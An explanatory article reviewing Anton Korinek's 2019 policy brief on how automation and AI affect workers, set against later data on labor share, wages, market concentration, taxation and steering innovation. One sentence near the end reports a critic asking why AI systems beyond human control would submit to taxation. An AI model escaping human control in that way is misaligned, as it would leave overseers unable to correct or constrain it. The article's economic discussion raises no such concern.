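# Anton Korinek's policy brief "Labor in the Age of Automation and Artificial Intelligence"

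## What is the brief, and what does it say has happened to workers?

*Labor in the Age of Automation and Artificial Intelligence* is a nine-page policy brief by the economist Anton Korinek about how technological change affects workers and what governments can do about it. It is dated January 2019, and Korinek presented it at the American Economic Association's annual meeting in January 2020. He argues that new technology has left ordinary American workers behind for about forty years, and that artificial intelligence (AI) will probably make this worse.

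After a short diagnosis, Korinek proposes three responses: compensating the people who lose from innovation, steering innovation in workers' favor, and curbing digital monopolies. The closing section, which he openly presents as speculation, is about an economy in which human labor has lost its value. The brief contains no equations, forecasts or modeled scenarios. For formal arguments, Korinek refers readers to his working papers, two of which he wrote with the economist Joseph Stiglitz.

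### The author and the network

Korinek worked in IT and finance for some years before taking his doctorate at Columbia in 2007, according to the University of Richmond's *More About Anton Korinek*. His early research dealt with financial crises and, as the Joint Vienna Institute's *Anton Korinek* adds, the regulation of capital flows in emerging economies. Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, dates Korinek's turn to AI to 2015, when he had just become a father and was watching AI improve quickly. He warned his future colleagues at the University of Virginia about the new direction before joining them. He was an associate professor there when he wrote the brief and is now a full professor.

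Korinek is on leave at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and leads research there on how "transformative AI could reshape the very nature of economic activity." THE Journal's *Anthropic to Study Risks and Economic Effects of Advanced AI* (March 2026) reported the appointment. The brief was published seven years earlier, before Anthropic was founded.

Korinek wrote the brief for Economists for Inclusive Prosperity, a network of academic economists directed by Suresh Naidu, Dani Rodrik and Gabriel Zucman. The network started with ten briefs and eleven founding members besides the directors, according to Rodrik's announcement, reposted in The Unassuming Economist's *Economics for Inclusive Prosperity (EfIP)*. In *Economics After Neoliberalism*, the three directors trace the idea for the network to a 2018 workshop where scholars from other disciplines treated economics as the source of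 the free-market policies they blamed for inequality. The directors wanted to show that mainstream economics supports quite different policies. In the World Economic Forum's *An economic manifesto to build a better world* (2019), Rodrik said the briefs should rest on empirical analysis and the ordinary tools of the discipline.

The founders summarize Korinek's brief in one paragraph. According to their summary, markets and governments shape the direction of technology, innovators may overestimate what labor costs society and so invest too much in replacing it, and governments could steer innovation as they already do by promoting green technology. They also mention his ideas on taxing land and specialized skills and his criticism of patent monopolies, but leave out the ending about the loss of labor's value. The revised essay (Naidu, Rodrik and Zucman 2020), in *Economics after Neoliberalism*,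 groups him with Daron Acemoglu and Max Kasy as economists who treat technology as something policy can shape.

### The diagnosis

In Korinek's telling, workers did well out of the first two centuries of the Industrial Revolution. Machines took over heavy and tedious work, displaced spinners and weavers (or at least their children) found better jobs, and workers' incomes rose about tenfold. Then, roughly four decades ago, the pattern broke. His evidence is American:

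- Since World War II the labor force participation rate of prime-age men, the share of men aged 25 to 54 who have a job or are looking for one, has dropped from 98% to 89%.
- The labor share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers and not to owners of capital, has dropped from 66% to 58%.
- The average real wage of "regular workers" has declined over four decades in which total US income almost tripled.
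- The top 1% have more than doubled their share of income, to about 20%, and the top 0.1% have tripled theirs, to nearly 10%.

The labor share has since gone further in the direction he feared. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, reported the weakest figure in a series that, as Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, notes, goes back to 1947. The third quarter was no better: in the bureau's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) series the share stood 1.6% below its level a year earlier. (That is 1.6 percent, not 1.6 percentage points.)

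The fall in workers' share since 2019 is probably smaller than the five-point gap between Korinek's 58% and 52.8%. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) includes a chart with the share at 66.2% in late 1960, close to the brief's starting point, but mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010. That range is below Korinek's 58%, which must come from another definition or an older version of the data.

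The size of the decline depends on how labor's share is measured. The bureau's series covers nonfarm businesses and includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their labor. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin concluded in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (2013) that this estimate accounted for about a third of the decline in the published figures up to then. A simpler measure divides all employee pay and benefits by gross domestic income. It stood at 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), which puts 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 in which less than half of US income went to workers. The two measures give different levels, but both are now at or near record lows.

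The timing of the fall in the labor share fits the brief less well. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports that the share stayed between 60% and 65% from World War II until early this century. Scheid (2026) gives averages of 62.4% for the 1980s and 61.7% for the 1990s, compared with 55.5% since the start of 2020. Most of the fall therefore came some twenty years after the break that Korinek describes. Ordinary workers lost ground mainly to better-paid workers in the 1980s and 1990s, and only later to owners of capital.

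Men's participation has hardly changed since the brief and was around 89% in 2025. Nearly half of the long decline came before the four decades Korinek discusses, as the rate had already fallen to about 94% by 1980. Prime-age women's participation more than doubled over the postwar period, so the rate for men does not indicate how much work there is in the economy.

Economists disagree about how much of US income goes to the top 1%. The World Inequality Database, to which Zucman contributes, still puts the share at around a fifth in the 2020s. Gerald Auten and David Splinter (2024), in *Income Inequality in the United States*, allocate the income missing from tax returns differently and estimate about 14% for 2019. They find that the top 1%'s share after taxes and transfers has barely increased since the 1960s.

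### Have real wages fallen?

Korinek infers from the wage claim that technology has hurt unskilled workers, but he does not specify the wage series, price index or exact years for that claim.

The closest official measure is the average hourly pay of production and nonsupervisory employees, who make up about four-fifths of the private workforce. Adjusted by the consumer price index, that wage peaked in the early 1970s and was still a few percent below the peak in 2018. It is roughly flat when measured from the late 1970s. By 2025 it was slightly above the old peak.

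The choice of price index affects the result more. The Federal Reserve prefers the personal consumption expenditures index, which usually rises a few tenths of a percentage point a year more slowly than the consumer price index. An annual gap of 0.4 points, compounded over forty years, adds about 17% to measured real wages, enough to turn a small decline into a modest gain.

Hourly wages also leave out benefits, which make up about 30% of what private employers spend on labor. Much of that money goes to health insurance, so it is unclear how much better off workers feel. Real hourly compensation, which includes benefits, grew 1.4% over the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. The labor share fell over the same period because output per hour grew faster. The labor share can fall while pay rises, but the brief doesn't clearly separate the two.

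Whether wages fell also depends on which workers are counted. *Real Wage Trends, 1979 to 2019* (Congressional Research Service, 2020) found that the median hourly wage rose by about 9% in forty years and the wage at the 90th percentile by about 41%. The median wage rose for women but fell for men. Korinek at one point describes "regular" workers as unskilled, and his claim of a decline holds up reasonably well for men without a college degree. For the typical worker of either sex, "stagnation" would have been a safer word. His comparison with total income also makes his argument look stronger than it is, because total income rose partly through population growth. Income per person roughly doubled.

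The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labor movement, found in *Strong wage growth for low-wage workers bucks the historic trend* (2025) that the real wage at the 10th percentile rose by about 15% between 2019 and 2024. In *The Unexpected Compression*, David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew (2023) estimated that low earners' catch-up had undone roughly a third of the increase since 1980 in the pay gap between high and low earners. They credit a tight labor market, in which low-paid workers could quit for better jobs. The gains have since slowed, and by 2025 the Atlanta Fed's wage tracker showed low-wage workers falling behind high-wage workers again. Still, the gains are evidence against the view that technology had already settled the future of unskilled pay.

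### Counting education as capital

College graduates did better, especially in the 1980s and 1990s. Korinek offers what he calls a "bleaker interpretation" of their success, which is the most unusual part of his diagnosis. He treats a skilled worker as an unskilled worker plus an education. Suppose people without a degree earn $40,000 and graduates earn $70,000. Then $40,000 of each graduate's pay is the reward for raw labor, and the other $30,000 is a return on human capital, meaning the investment in education. Adding up that extra pay for all graduates and dividing by national income gives the human capital share:

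human capital share = (graduate wage − non-graduate wage) × number of graduates ÷ national income

The raw labor share is the labor share minus the human capital share. Korinek gives the following figures for the United States, except for the traditional capital row, which is the remainder.

| Share of national income | 1967 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw labor | 57% | under 40% |
| Human capital | 5.6% | 18.2% |
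| Traditional capital | about 37% | about 42% |

By this measure, more than three-fifths of the economy's output goes to capital, including human capital. But raw labor's share fell by a little over 17 percentage points while human capital's share rose by 12.6, so nearly three-quarters of the shift went to people who work for a living.

The formula also depends on the number of graduates, not just their pay. About one American adult in ten had a bachelor's degree in 1967, and about one in three did in 2017. If graduates' extra pay had only kept pace with average income, a tripling in their number would have raised the human capital share from 5.6% to about 17%. Much of the apparent decline in labor's share may therefore just reflect more people getting degrees. When a truck driver's daughter becomes an accountant, the method counts most of her extra pay as capital income, and it is hard to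 see that as a loss for workers.

The split also assumes that graduates would have earned the same as everyone else if they had skipped college. Some would have earned more anyway because of ability or family connections, and the method counts that extra income as a return to education. It assigns no human capital to an electrician with twenty years' experience. Human capital is also an unusual kind of capital, since its owner cannot sell it and has to work to earn a return on it.

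Korinek's defense is that pay for effort and a return on an investment are different things to the person receiving them. Education is increasingly expensive, and its cost offsets much of the return. That is a fair point about how much better off graduates are. But it is a reason to subtract the cost of college, and the 18.2% figure is the extra pay before any such deduction.

### Technology, trade or power?

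Korinek writes that the decline in unskilled wages "strongly suggests" that technological change has, on balance, reduced demand for unskilled labor. He also names trade liberalization, weaker unions, less generous redistribution and tax policies that favor the rich as causes. He adds that technology partly drove many of these, but he does not estimate how much each contributed. The wage decline alone cannot show this, since every cause on his list would have the same effect.

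Other economists have estimated how much different causes contributed. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2022), in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality*, attribute 50% to 70% of the change in the US wage structure since 1980 to automation, which held down the pay of groups that had specialized in routine tasks. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman (2014), in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*, attribute about half of the worldwide fall in labor's share of income to cheaper investment goods, including computers. Elsby and his coauthors, by contrast, found offshoring the most promising explanation for the decline in the United States. Lawrence Mishel and Josh Bivens (2021), in *Identifying the policy levers generating wage suppression and wage inequality*, attribute more than half of the gap between productivity and median pay to high unemployment, weakened unions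 and globalization. These estimates can't be added together because they measure contributions to different outcomes, but they make it hard to defend an explanation that relies on technology alone or leaves it out.

Bivens and Zipperer (2024), in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, argue against the brief's emphasis. They see employers' power over workers as the root problem and say people too often invoke technology "as a distraction from these deeper problems." International comparisons give their view some support. Jason Furman, writing for the Economic Innovation Group (2024), points out that the United States has the least regulated labor market in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the second-lowest union bargaining power, yet ranks toward the bottom in prime-age employment. Other rich countries have had access to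 much the same machines and software, so something besides technology must explain the difference.

Accounts differ even on how technology harms workers. Equitable Growth's *New working paper examines the evolution of economic thought* describes four frameworks that Autor distinguishes, from a race between education and the demand for skill to a present "era of Artificial Intelligence uncertainty." Korinek's remark that the economy seemed to need less and less unskilled labor fits the first framework. In the next, polarization, computers cut into routine middle-wage jobs, while many low-paid service jobs survived. The think tank ITIF's *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026) rejects the worry altogether. Korinek attributes that position to many economists and responds that no natural law makes progress raise wages.

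None of the brief's figures measures modern AI. Korinek said so on his slides for the 2020 meeting, which have the same title as the brief. It is less clear whether the newest figures reflect AI. Scheid credits AI with part of the productivity growth behind this year's record-low labor share, while Korinek told Cole in September 2026 that in the macroeconomic data "you can't really see AI anywhere yet."

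## How would the brief share the gains and curb digital monopolies?

Korinek first proposes compensating workers for their losses. A better technology lets the economy produce more from the same inputs, so if unskilled workers end up with less, other people must have received all the extra output plus part of what those workers used to earn. Korinek calls this shift of existing income "technological redistribution", and it happens because an innovation changes prices and wages. He uses "social redistribution" for the taxes, transfers and public services that can move the income back.

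Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an innovation raises total output from 100 to 110 while unskilled workers' income falls from 40 to 30.

| | Before | After the innovation | After a transfer of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled workers | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Everyone else | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| Total | 100 | 110 | 110 |

Everyone else gains 20, of which 10 is new output and 10 comes from workers' pay. A transfer of 10 puts the workers back where they started and leaves the others 10 ahead. This is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes some people better off and nobody worse off. Any larger transfer, up to 20, would also qualify, so people could still disagree about the amount.

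Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, derive the split from a model in which machines can do exactly what workers do. Output depends on capital K and on labor, which is the sum of human labor H and machine labor M. If w is the wage and r the return on a unit of capital, all output goes to one or the other:

Y = w(H + M) + rK

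Adding one machine worker raises output by w, and the new machine earns all of it. But labor is now more plentiful, so w falls, and capital is relatively scarcer, so r rises. Since no new output is left over, existing labor loses exactly what capital gains.

This result holds while the amount of capital is fixed. Over time, higher returns attract investment, and in the simplest version of the model the wage recovers completely. But if production also needs something that nobody can make more of, such as land, real wages fall permanently and landowners collect the gains.

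Korinek and Stiglitz also argue that compensation is a matter of efficiency as well as fairness. People who didn't yet know whether they would become workers or innovators would want insurance against losing their livelihood to a machine. Nobody sells such insurance, partly because it is hard to write a contract about something that hasn't been invented, but redistribution can take its place.

Compensation may still be unaffordable. In the example, the innovation adds only 10 units of output. If the taxes needed to fund compensation discouraged so much work and investment that output fell by more than 10, no transfer could leave everyone at least as well off as before. Korinek and Stiglitz accept that workers would then be rational to oppose the innovation.

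### The case of the radiologists

The brief's example is an AI system that replaces radiologists. Output grows because diagnosis improves and hospitals use more of it. Radiologists' pay falls, but nurses and the specialists who rely on radiologists earn more because they can now do more without waiting for an expensive colleague.

To reverse the redistribution, the government would have to tax the nurses' raises and send the money to the radiologists. It couldn't tell how much of each raise was due to the AI, because no tax office knows what a nurse would have earned without the AI. The tax would also make extra work less attractive to nurses, and many people would think it unfair to tax nurses for the benefit of doctors who still earn more.

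So far, radiologists haven't needed this financial support. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, and in 2017 Korinek and Stiglitz listed many applications of radiology among the areas where machines had recently overtaken people. But Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) reported that American residency programs offered a record 1,208 radiology positions in 2025 and that vacancy rates were at all-time highs. Average pay was about $520,000, roughly 48% more than in 2015. The New York Times reported that year that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55% since Hinton's remark, even though the clinic used AI widely.

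Mousa's explanation is that reading images is only part of a radiologist's job, that models do worse in hospitals than on test data, and that regulators and insurers are wary of leaving a machine in charge. Faster reading also leads doctors to order more scans. AI has kept improving, so radiologists' pay could still fall. But the episode strengthens Korinek's case against finely targeted compensation, because a fund set up for radiologists in 2019 would have helped one of the best-paid and most sought-after groups in medicine.

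### Windfalls first, then a safety net

Some windfalls are easier to tax. If a technology boom raises land values in a city, the landowners have done nothing to earn the gain, and a tax can't make them produce less land. Korinek therefore prefers taxing such gains to a robot tax, which makes new machines more expensive and so gives up some of the extra output that was supposed to pay for the compensation. (Whether a robot tax could usefully change what gets invented is a separate question.)

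The brief suggests higher property taxes for this purpose, which is a little imprecise, because an ordinary property tax also falls on buildings, and people build less when buildings are taxed. The argument works for a tax on land alone. Korinek and Stiglitz extend it to machines that were already in place when their returns unexpectedly jumped, but they concede that the government would have to distinguish old capital from new. Investors who expect the next windfall to be taxed may also invest less.

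A bigger limitation of a land tax is that the gains often go to something other than land. In the radiology example, they raise nurses' wages, which a land tax doesn't capture. Korinek's fallback is a progressive income tax, with higher rates for people who earn more, and a safety net for anyone whose income collapses. He calls this a second-best solution, meaning the best available when the ideal one isn't feasible. It compensates displaced workers without requiring proof that a machine was responsible, but it covers only part of most losses, so it can't guarantee that nobody will be worse off.

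Even that requires winners and losers to live under the same government. Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz (2022) point out in *Technological Progress and Artificial Intelligence* that automation could reduce demand for the cheap labor that many developing countries' exports depend on. The winners would then be abroad, and transfers between countries are voluntary and small.

### From information goods to superstar firms

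Korinek's case against digital monopolies starts with what he calls information goods, which include software and the business methods that Walmart and Starbucks copy from one location to the next. Many people can use an information good without using it up, but its owner can still exclude others through patents, copyright or secrecy.

Digital goods are expensive to create and cost almost nothing to copy. It is therefore cheapest for society to develop each one once and distribute it to everybody, which favors a single large seller. That seller can charge far more than the cost of a copy. Some markup is necessary to recover the cost of development, but it also excludes customers who would have paid what a copy costs to make. Platforms such as Facebook have a further advantage, because each new user makes them more attractive to the next.

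Korinek and Ng (2017), in *The Macroeconomics of Superstars*, model who gets the savings. A firm pays a fixed cost to automate a fraction of the tasks in its industry, which lowers its cost per unit, while its rivals continue as before. Suppose the rivals' cost is $100 and customers respond to prices in such a way that an unchallenged monopolist would charge 1.5 times its own unit cost. (These numbers are an illustration.)

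- If automation cuts the firm's cost to $80, it would like to charge $120 but has to stay just below $100. It keeps nearly all of the $20 saving, and customers get almost nothing.
- If automation cuts the cost to $40, the firm charges $60. It still makes $20 a unit, on much larger sales, and customers save $40.

Across the whole economy, small cost savings from digital innovation go entirely to the superstar firms' profits, and labor and ordinary capital receive smaller shares of income. Once the savings pass a threshold, the shares stop changing and everyone's income grows with output. By this reasoning, digital innovations that are only slightly better than what they replace are the worst for workers.

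Korinek would prefer governments to pay for information goods and give them away, as the US defense research agency DARPA did with the early internet. He acknowledges the main objection, that private companies are often better at turning ideas into products. Steve Jobs, for example, was probably better at designing iPhones than DARPA would have been. Where society relies on private firms, Korinek would weaken intellectual property rights or charge companies licensing fees for the publicly funded technology they build on. For platforms, he proposes data portability, so that users could let a start-up see the friend network or search history that an established company holds. He also proposes interoperability, with common standards that would let competing services exchange data.

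Korinek infers from record profits that current protection goes well beyond what innovators need. Those profits are weaker evidence than they seem. Korinek and Stiglitz themselves describe innovation as a lottery in which a few entrepreneurs earn gigantic sums and most earn little. The winners' profits have to be large enough to justify the losers' attempts, so looking only at the winners makes the reward seem more excessive than it was.

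### Does digitization explain the rise in market power?

The brief attributes "most of the rise of market power in recent decades" to digitization and information goods, citing a 2018 version of Korinek's paper with Ng. In the 2017 version, Korinek and Ng more cautiously call superstar technology a "distinct and very plausible explanation." They draw on Simcha Barkai's estimate that labor and ordinary capital each lost about 7 percentage points of US output between 1984 and 2014, while pure profits gained 14. They interpret these as largely superstar profits, but Barkai's figures don't show how much of the increase came from digital technology.

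Good evidence supports part of the claim. James Bessen (2020), in *Industry Concentration and Information Technology*, estimated that firms' own software accounts for most of the growth in US industry concentration. Tambe, Hitt and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Capital and Superstar Firms*, found that digital capital had grown to at least a quarter of firms' assets and was far more concentrated in a few firms than other assets. But they also found that digital capital predicted higher productivity about three years later. A firm can grow large because it is better, so concentration alone doesn't prove that it overcharges.

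The evidence on markups is more disputed. Korinek and Ng cite an estimate by Jan De Loecker and Jan Eeckhout that the average markup rose from 18% in 1980 to 67% in 2014. James Traina (2018) found only a modest increase once he counted marketing and management among firms' operating costs. The timing is also awkward, since concentration in Korinek and Ng's data was still falling in the early 1990s, well after markups had started to rise.

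Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon (2018) found that European markets had become more competitive than American ones, despite having access to much the same technology, and they credited tougher and more independent regulators. Digitization is probably a major cause of concentration, but the evidence does not support attributing "most of the rise of market power" to it.

A few people could also capture the gains without any monopoly. In the model of *Digital Abundance Meets Scarce Architects* (2025), production needs ordinary labor, capital and a third input that is hard to expand. As machines become plentiful, whoever supplies the scarce input takes a growing share of income. Antitrust policy would do little about that, but a tax on the returns to scarcity might help.

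### What to tax when wages shrink

Korinek's fallback is a progressive tax. One weakness, which the brief doesn't discuss, is that governments now raise much of their money by taxing wages. Korinek (2024) wrote in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* that revenue would have to shift toward taxes on capital or new forms of value-added tax. He and Lee Lockwood, a colleague at the University of Virginia, have since worked out which of the two should come first.

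Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a tax on labor can raise. If s is the labor share and ε measures how strongly people reduce their work when the tax rises, then

maximum labor tax revenue ÷ output = s ÷ (1 + εs)

With ε at 0.5, chosen here for illustration, the ceiling on labor tax revenue is 46% of output when labor earns 60% of income. It drops to 26% when labor's share is 30%, and to under 10% when the share is 10%. American governments currently collect about 25% of output in taxes. At a labor share of 30%, wage taxes could just about replace all of that revenue, but only at a rate of 87%. Total wages might still grow if AI made the economy much larger, so the formula does not predict that labor tax revenue will fall in dollars.

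Korinek and Lockwood would rely mostly on taxing consumption as long as people remain the main consumers. A consumption tax at a constant rate applies to both wages and existing wealth when people spend them, and it doesn't penalize saving. Combined with an equal payment to everyone, it is also progressive. They estimate that replacing all US taxes this way would require a rate of roughly 37.5% on top of prices. Evasion and untaxed household work limit how high the rate can go, and when it reaches those limits, they see a supporting role for taxes on capital.

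Korinek and Lockwood share the brief's preference for taxing windfalls but list more targets, including land, radio spectrum, orbital slots, unique datasets and monopoly profits. They warn that a high return may just be the reward for a risky investment, a problem that also weakens the brief's inference from record profits. They still rank robot taxes low at this stage, along with taxes on computing hardware, because both discourage productive investment. They prefer a tax on AI services sold to consumers, which could use existing sales tax systems.

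Korinek and Lockwood's advice changes if AI systems come to own most capital and reinvest the proceeds without any person consuming them. A consumption tax would then miss most of the economy, so taxes on robots and computing hardware become primary tools. Korinek and Lockwood compare the problem to harvesting a growing tree, where cutting more today leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at around 4%. This tax applies to the capital stock, so it is much heavier than a 4% tax on profits. Under different but standard assumptions about how people trade off present and future consumption, the best rate rises to about 11%.

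Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, finds the program less radical than it sounds. Most rich countries already have a value-added tax, and most tax dividends, capital gains and corporate profits, whatever the theory recommends. He thinks the harder problems are what to do for people who lose their careers and how to keep the economic system legitimate in the public's eyes. He also asks why AI systems beyond human control would allow anyone to tax them. Korinek and Lockwood's model does not address this question because it assumes that the government can collect the taxes.

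### Concentration among AI developers

AI models closely fit the brief's description of information goods. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing power used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, while OpenAI charged about $1 for 100,000 tokens (word fragments) of output from its GPT-4o model. The brief's logic implies that one company should have taken over the market.

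In September 2023 that looked likely, because OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of other models. But by November 2024, sixteen developers had produced models better than the original GPT-4, several of them free to download. OpenAI had cut its price for a given amount of output by 92% in under twenty months, and prices in the industry barely covered the cost of running the models. In late 2026, still no single company dominates the market. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer leading models, and the best freely downloadable ones are some months behind.

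Korinek and Vipra explain why the AI market might still become concentrated. Training costs are rising so fast that a market of a given size can support fewer and fewer developers. Users tend to stay with the product they know. A company with the best model can also use it to build the next one faster, an advantage that ordinary platforms never had. But network effects are weaker than on those platforms, because a ChatGPT user gains little when somebody else signs up.

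Their remedies extend the brief's ideas about data and interoperability. They discuss shared training data, common technical standards that make it easier to switch models, closer scrutiny of mergers and exclusive cloud deals, and rules against favoring some customers over others. The brief overlooks that sharing data can conflict with privacy law and that giving away very capable models may be dangerous.

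Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia controlled 98% of the market for the graphics processors used in data centers. When AI developers compete away their own profits and all depend on one supplier, that supplier collects much of the monopoly rent, the income a firm earns above its costs because it faces too little competition. Korinek and Lockwood treat chipmakers separately from the companies that buy the chips, because taxing a chipmaker's monopoly profits would not discourage investment the way a tax on the hardware would.

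## Can innovation be steered in workers' favor?

Compensation and competition policy deal with existing innovations, but Korinek also wants governments to influence which innovations people develop. He calls this steering technological progress. He imagines an inventor who finds a way to replace thousands of unskilled workers with a handful of skilled ones. Buyers will pay for the invention based on the wages it saves them, so its price doesn't reflect the income the workers lose. Pollution is a familiar case of the same problem. A factory owner has no financial reason to count the harm from smoke, and most economists want governments to correct for that. Korinek applies this reasoning to inequality wherever transfers can't realistically make up for the loss.

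### Why lost wages usually don't count

A pecuniary externality is a gain or loss that one person's decision causes for others by changing prices or wages. Suppose a new bakery pushes the price of a loaf down by 50 cents. The old bakery loses 50 cents on each loaf it sells, and its customers gain the same amount. Smoke, by contrast, makes people ill without making anyone else healthier. An economist who only wants to know whether total income has risen can therefore ignore the old bakery's loss, but not the smoke.

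That shortcut fails once it matters who gains and who loses. The test then becomes

change in welfare = Σ gᵢ × Δyᵢ

where Δyᵢ is the change in group i's income and gᵢ is the value society places on an extra dollar for that group. In the earlier example, unskilled workers lost 10 and everyone else gained 20. Without compensation, welfare changes by 20 times the others' weight minus 10 times the workers' weight. The innovation therefore lowers welfare if a dollar to workers counts more than twice as much as a dollar to the others. Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. On that assumption, the innovation fails the test when the others earn more than twice what the workers do.

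If 10 could be transferred at no cost, the same innovation would pass under any weights. The case for steering therefore depends on how hard it is to compensate people.

### Research money, prices and persuasion

Korinek would start with government-funded research. Governments could favor intelligence assistance, his term for AI designed to make workers more capable rather than replace them. Such systems might give unskilled people access to better jobs. He thinks private developers would probably keep most of the returns, whereas a government could give the systems away or sell them at cost.

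Korinek would also use taxes, subsidies and regulation. If officials can tell whether a type of innovation helps or hurts low earners, they could subsidize the helpful kind or lengthen its patents, and tax the harmful kind or shorten its patents. Longer patents fit badly with the rest of the brief, because they would prolong the monopoly pricing that Korinek wants to curb.

If officials can't tell, he suggests subsidizing the employment of low-skilled workers. Cheaper labor gives inventors less reason to save on it, much as a carbon price gives them more reason to save on carbon. There is good evidence that inventors respond this way. In *Induced Automation* (2021), Antoine Dechezleprêtre, David Hémous, Morten Olsen and colleagues estimated that a 1% rise in low-skilled wages leads firms to produce 2% to 5% more automation innovations.

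Finally, Korinek hopes to persuade innovators, many of whom care about their effect on society. His rule of thumb is that automating an existing process is more likely to hurt workers than inventing a product that meets a new need. He also suggests that charities funded by technology billionaires invest in intelligence assistance. In later slides, Korinek (2023) cites the green movement as inspiration.

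Steering innovation in workers' favor does not require banning automation. The Partnership on AI (2021), a nonprofit that brings together AI companies and civil society groups, argues that job losses are acceptable as long as better jobs replace the old ones and displaced workers can realistically learn the skills they need for them.

### Google Maps and Waymo

In a January 2020 talk, Korinek illustrated the choice with "Google Maps vs Waymo." In slides from *Steering Technological Progress* (2022), Korinek and Stiglitz explain that Google Maps has enabled millions of people to earn money as drivers, while Waymo, a self-driving car company that began as a Google project, threatens to put millions out of work.

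The example is not clear-cut. Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argue in *Do We Want Less Automation?* (2023) that automating one person's task can augment somebody else. London's taxi drivers spend years memorizing the city's streets. Navigation software such as Google Maps automated that skill and made it less valuable, but it also helped people without the skill compete for the same passengers.

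In *Drivers of Disruption?* (2018), Thor Berger, Chinchih Chen and Carl Benedikt Frey estimated that Uber's arrival in American cities reduced conventional taxi drivers' earnings by about 10%, while the total number of drivers grew. Uber relied on much more than digital maps, but the pattern is what Agrawal and his coauthors would expect.

Korinek and Stiglitz accept part of this. In the 2021 draft of *Steering Technological Progress*, they write that tools which raise workers' productivity can lower their pay, and that this seems to have happened in ride-sharing. Suppose an app lets each driver complete 50% more trips, but passengers want only 20% more. Passengers then need a fifth fewer drivers, which puts downward pressure on drivers' pay. In the brief, Korinek expects intelligence assistance to greatly increase demand for unskilled labor and doesn't mention this possibility.

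In call centers, another of their examples, AI can make beginners much better at the job and still leave employers needing fewer of them. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems support agents solved per hour by 15% on average, and by about 30% among the least experienced. But in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, including customer service, had fallen by about 13% relative to less exposed jobs. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate work.

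### The Korinek–Stiglitz model

Korinek and Stiglitz released *Steering Technological Progress* as a working paper in May 2025 and published a new version in March 2026. The 2021 draft sets out the basic model, in which people have different amounts of capital and different kinds of labor. Competitive firms hire both and choose a technology. The government can't transfer income, so it can influence what people earn only by changing which technology firms choose.

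Without intervention, the firms choose the technology that produces the most. A government that applies the welfare test will almost always choose a slightly different one. Because output is near its maximum there, a small change in technology reduces output by almost nothing, but it can move a noticeable amount of income toward people who have less.

One application deals with automation. Production consists of many tasks, each done by either capital or labor, and the fraction of tasks that firms automate equals capital's share of income. Suppose firms would automate 60% of tasks. If the government puts 40% of the welfare weight on capital owners and 60% on workers, and well-being rises with the logarithm of income, it would stop at about 50%. (These numbers are an illustration.)

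| | Firms' choice | Government's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks automated | 60% | 50% |
| Total output | 100 | 98 |
| Workers' income | 40 | 49 |
| Capital owners' income | 60 | 49 |

Workers gain 9 while the economy loses only 2. However, the example makes steering look better than it is because it holds the amount of capital fixed. Capital owners who lose 18% of their income would probably invest less, which would reduce workers' gains over time.

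Korinek summarizes the properties that make an innovation good for workers in an article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*:

- It makes workers more productive and doesn't just take over their work.
- A large share of the value it creates goes to labor.
- It serves a large market where customers buy much more when the price falls.
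- The workers who benefit are relatively poor.

The last property distinguishes steering from protecting jobs in general. It gives no reason to protect radiologists' jobs, for example, if cheaper scans would help people who earn far less.

The 2021 draft also deals with employers' power. The only worker who can do a job can bargain for more pay, so a firm may prefer a less productive technology that makes its workers easy to replace. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore see a role in decisions about new technology for unions and works councils, which are elected bodies that represent employees. This partly addresses the criticism that the brief blames technology for problems caused by employers' power.

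### When does steering stop being worthwhile?

The 2021 draft left open how to combine steering with an imperfect welfare state. In the newest version, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) find that steering brings larger benefits when safety nets are less efficient.

To see why, compare the innovation that gives others 20 and costs workers 10 with a smaller one that gives each group 3. If the government could move money without loss, it should welcome the larger innovation and share the gains. But suppose only 50 cents of every dollar it takes from the others reaches workers, with the rest lost to administration and weaker incentives to work. To put workers 3 ahead, the government would have to deliver 13 to them, which would cost the others 26. The others gained only 20, so they would end up 6 behind, whereas the smaller innovation would leave both groups 3 ahead. In this example, steering innovation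 is better than redistributing the gains whenever less than about 76 cents of each dollar reaches workers.

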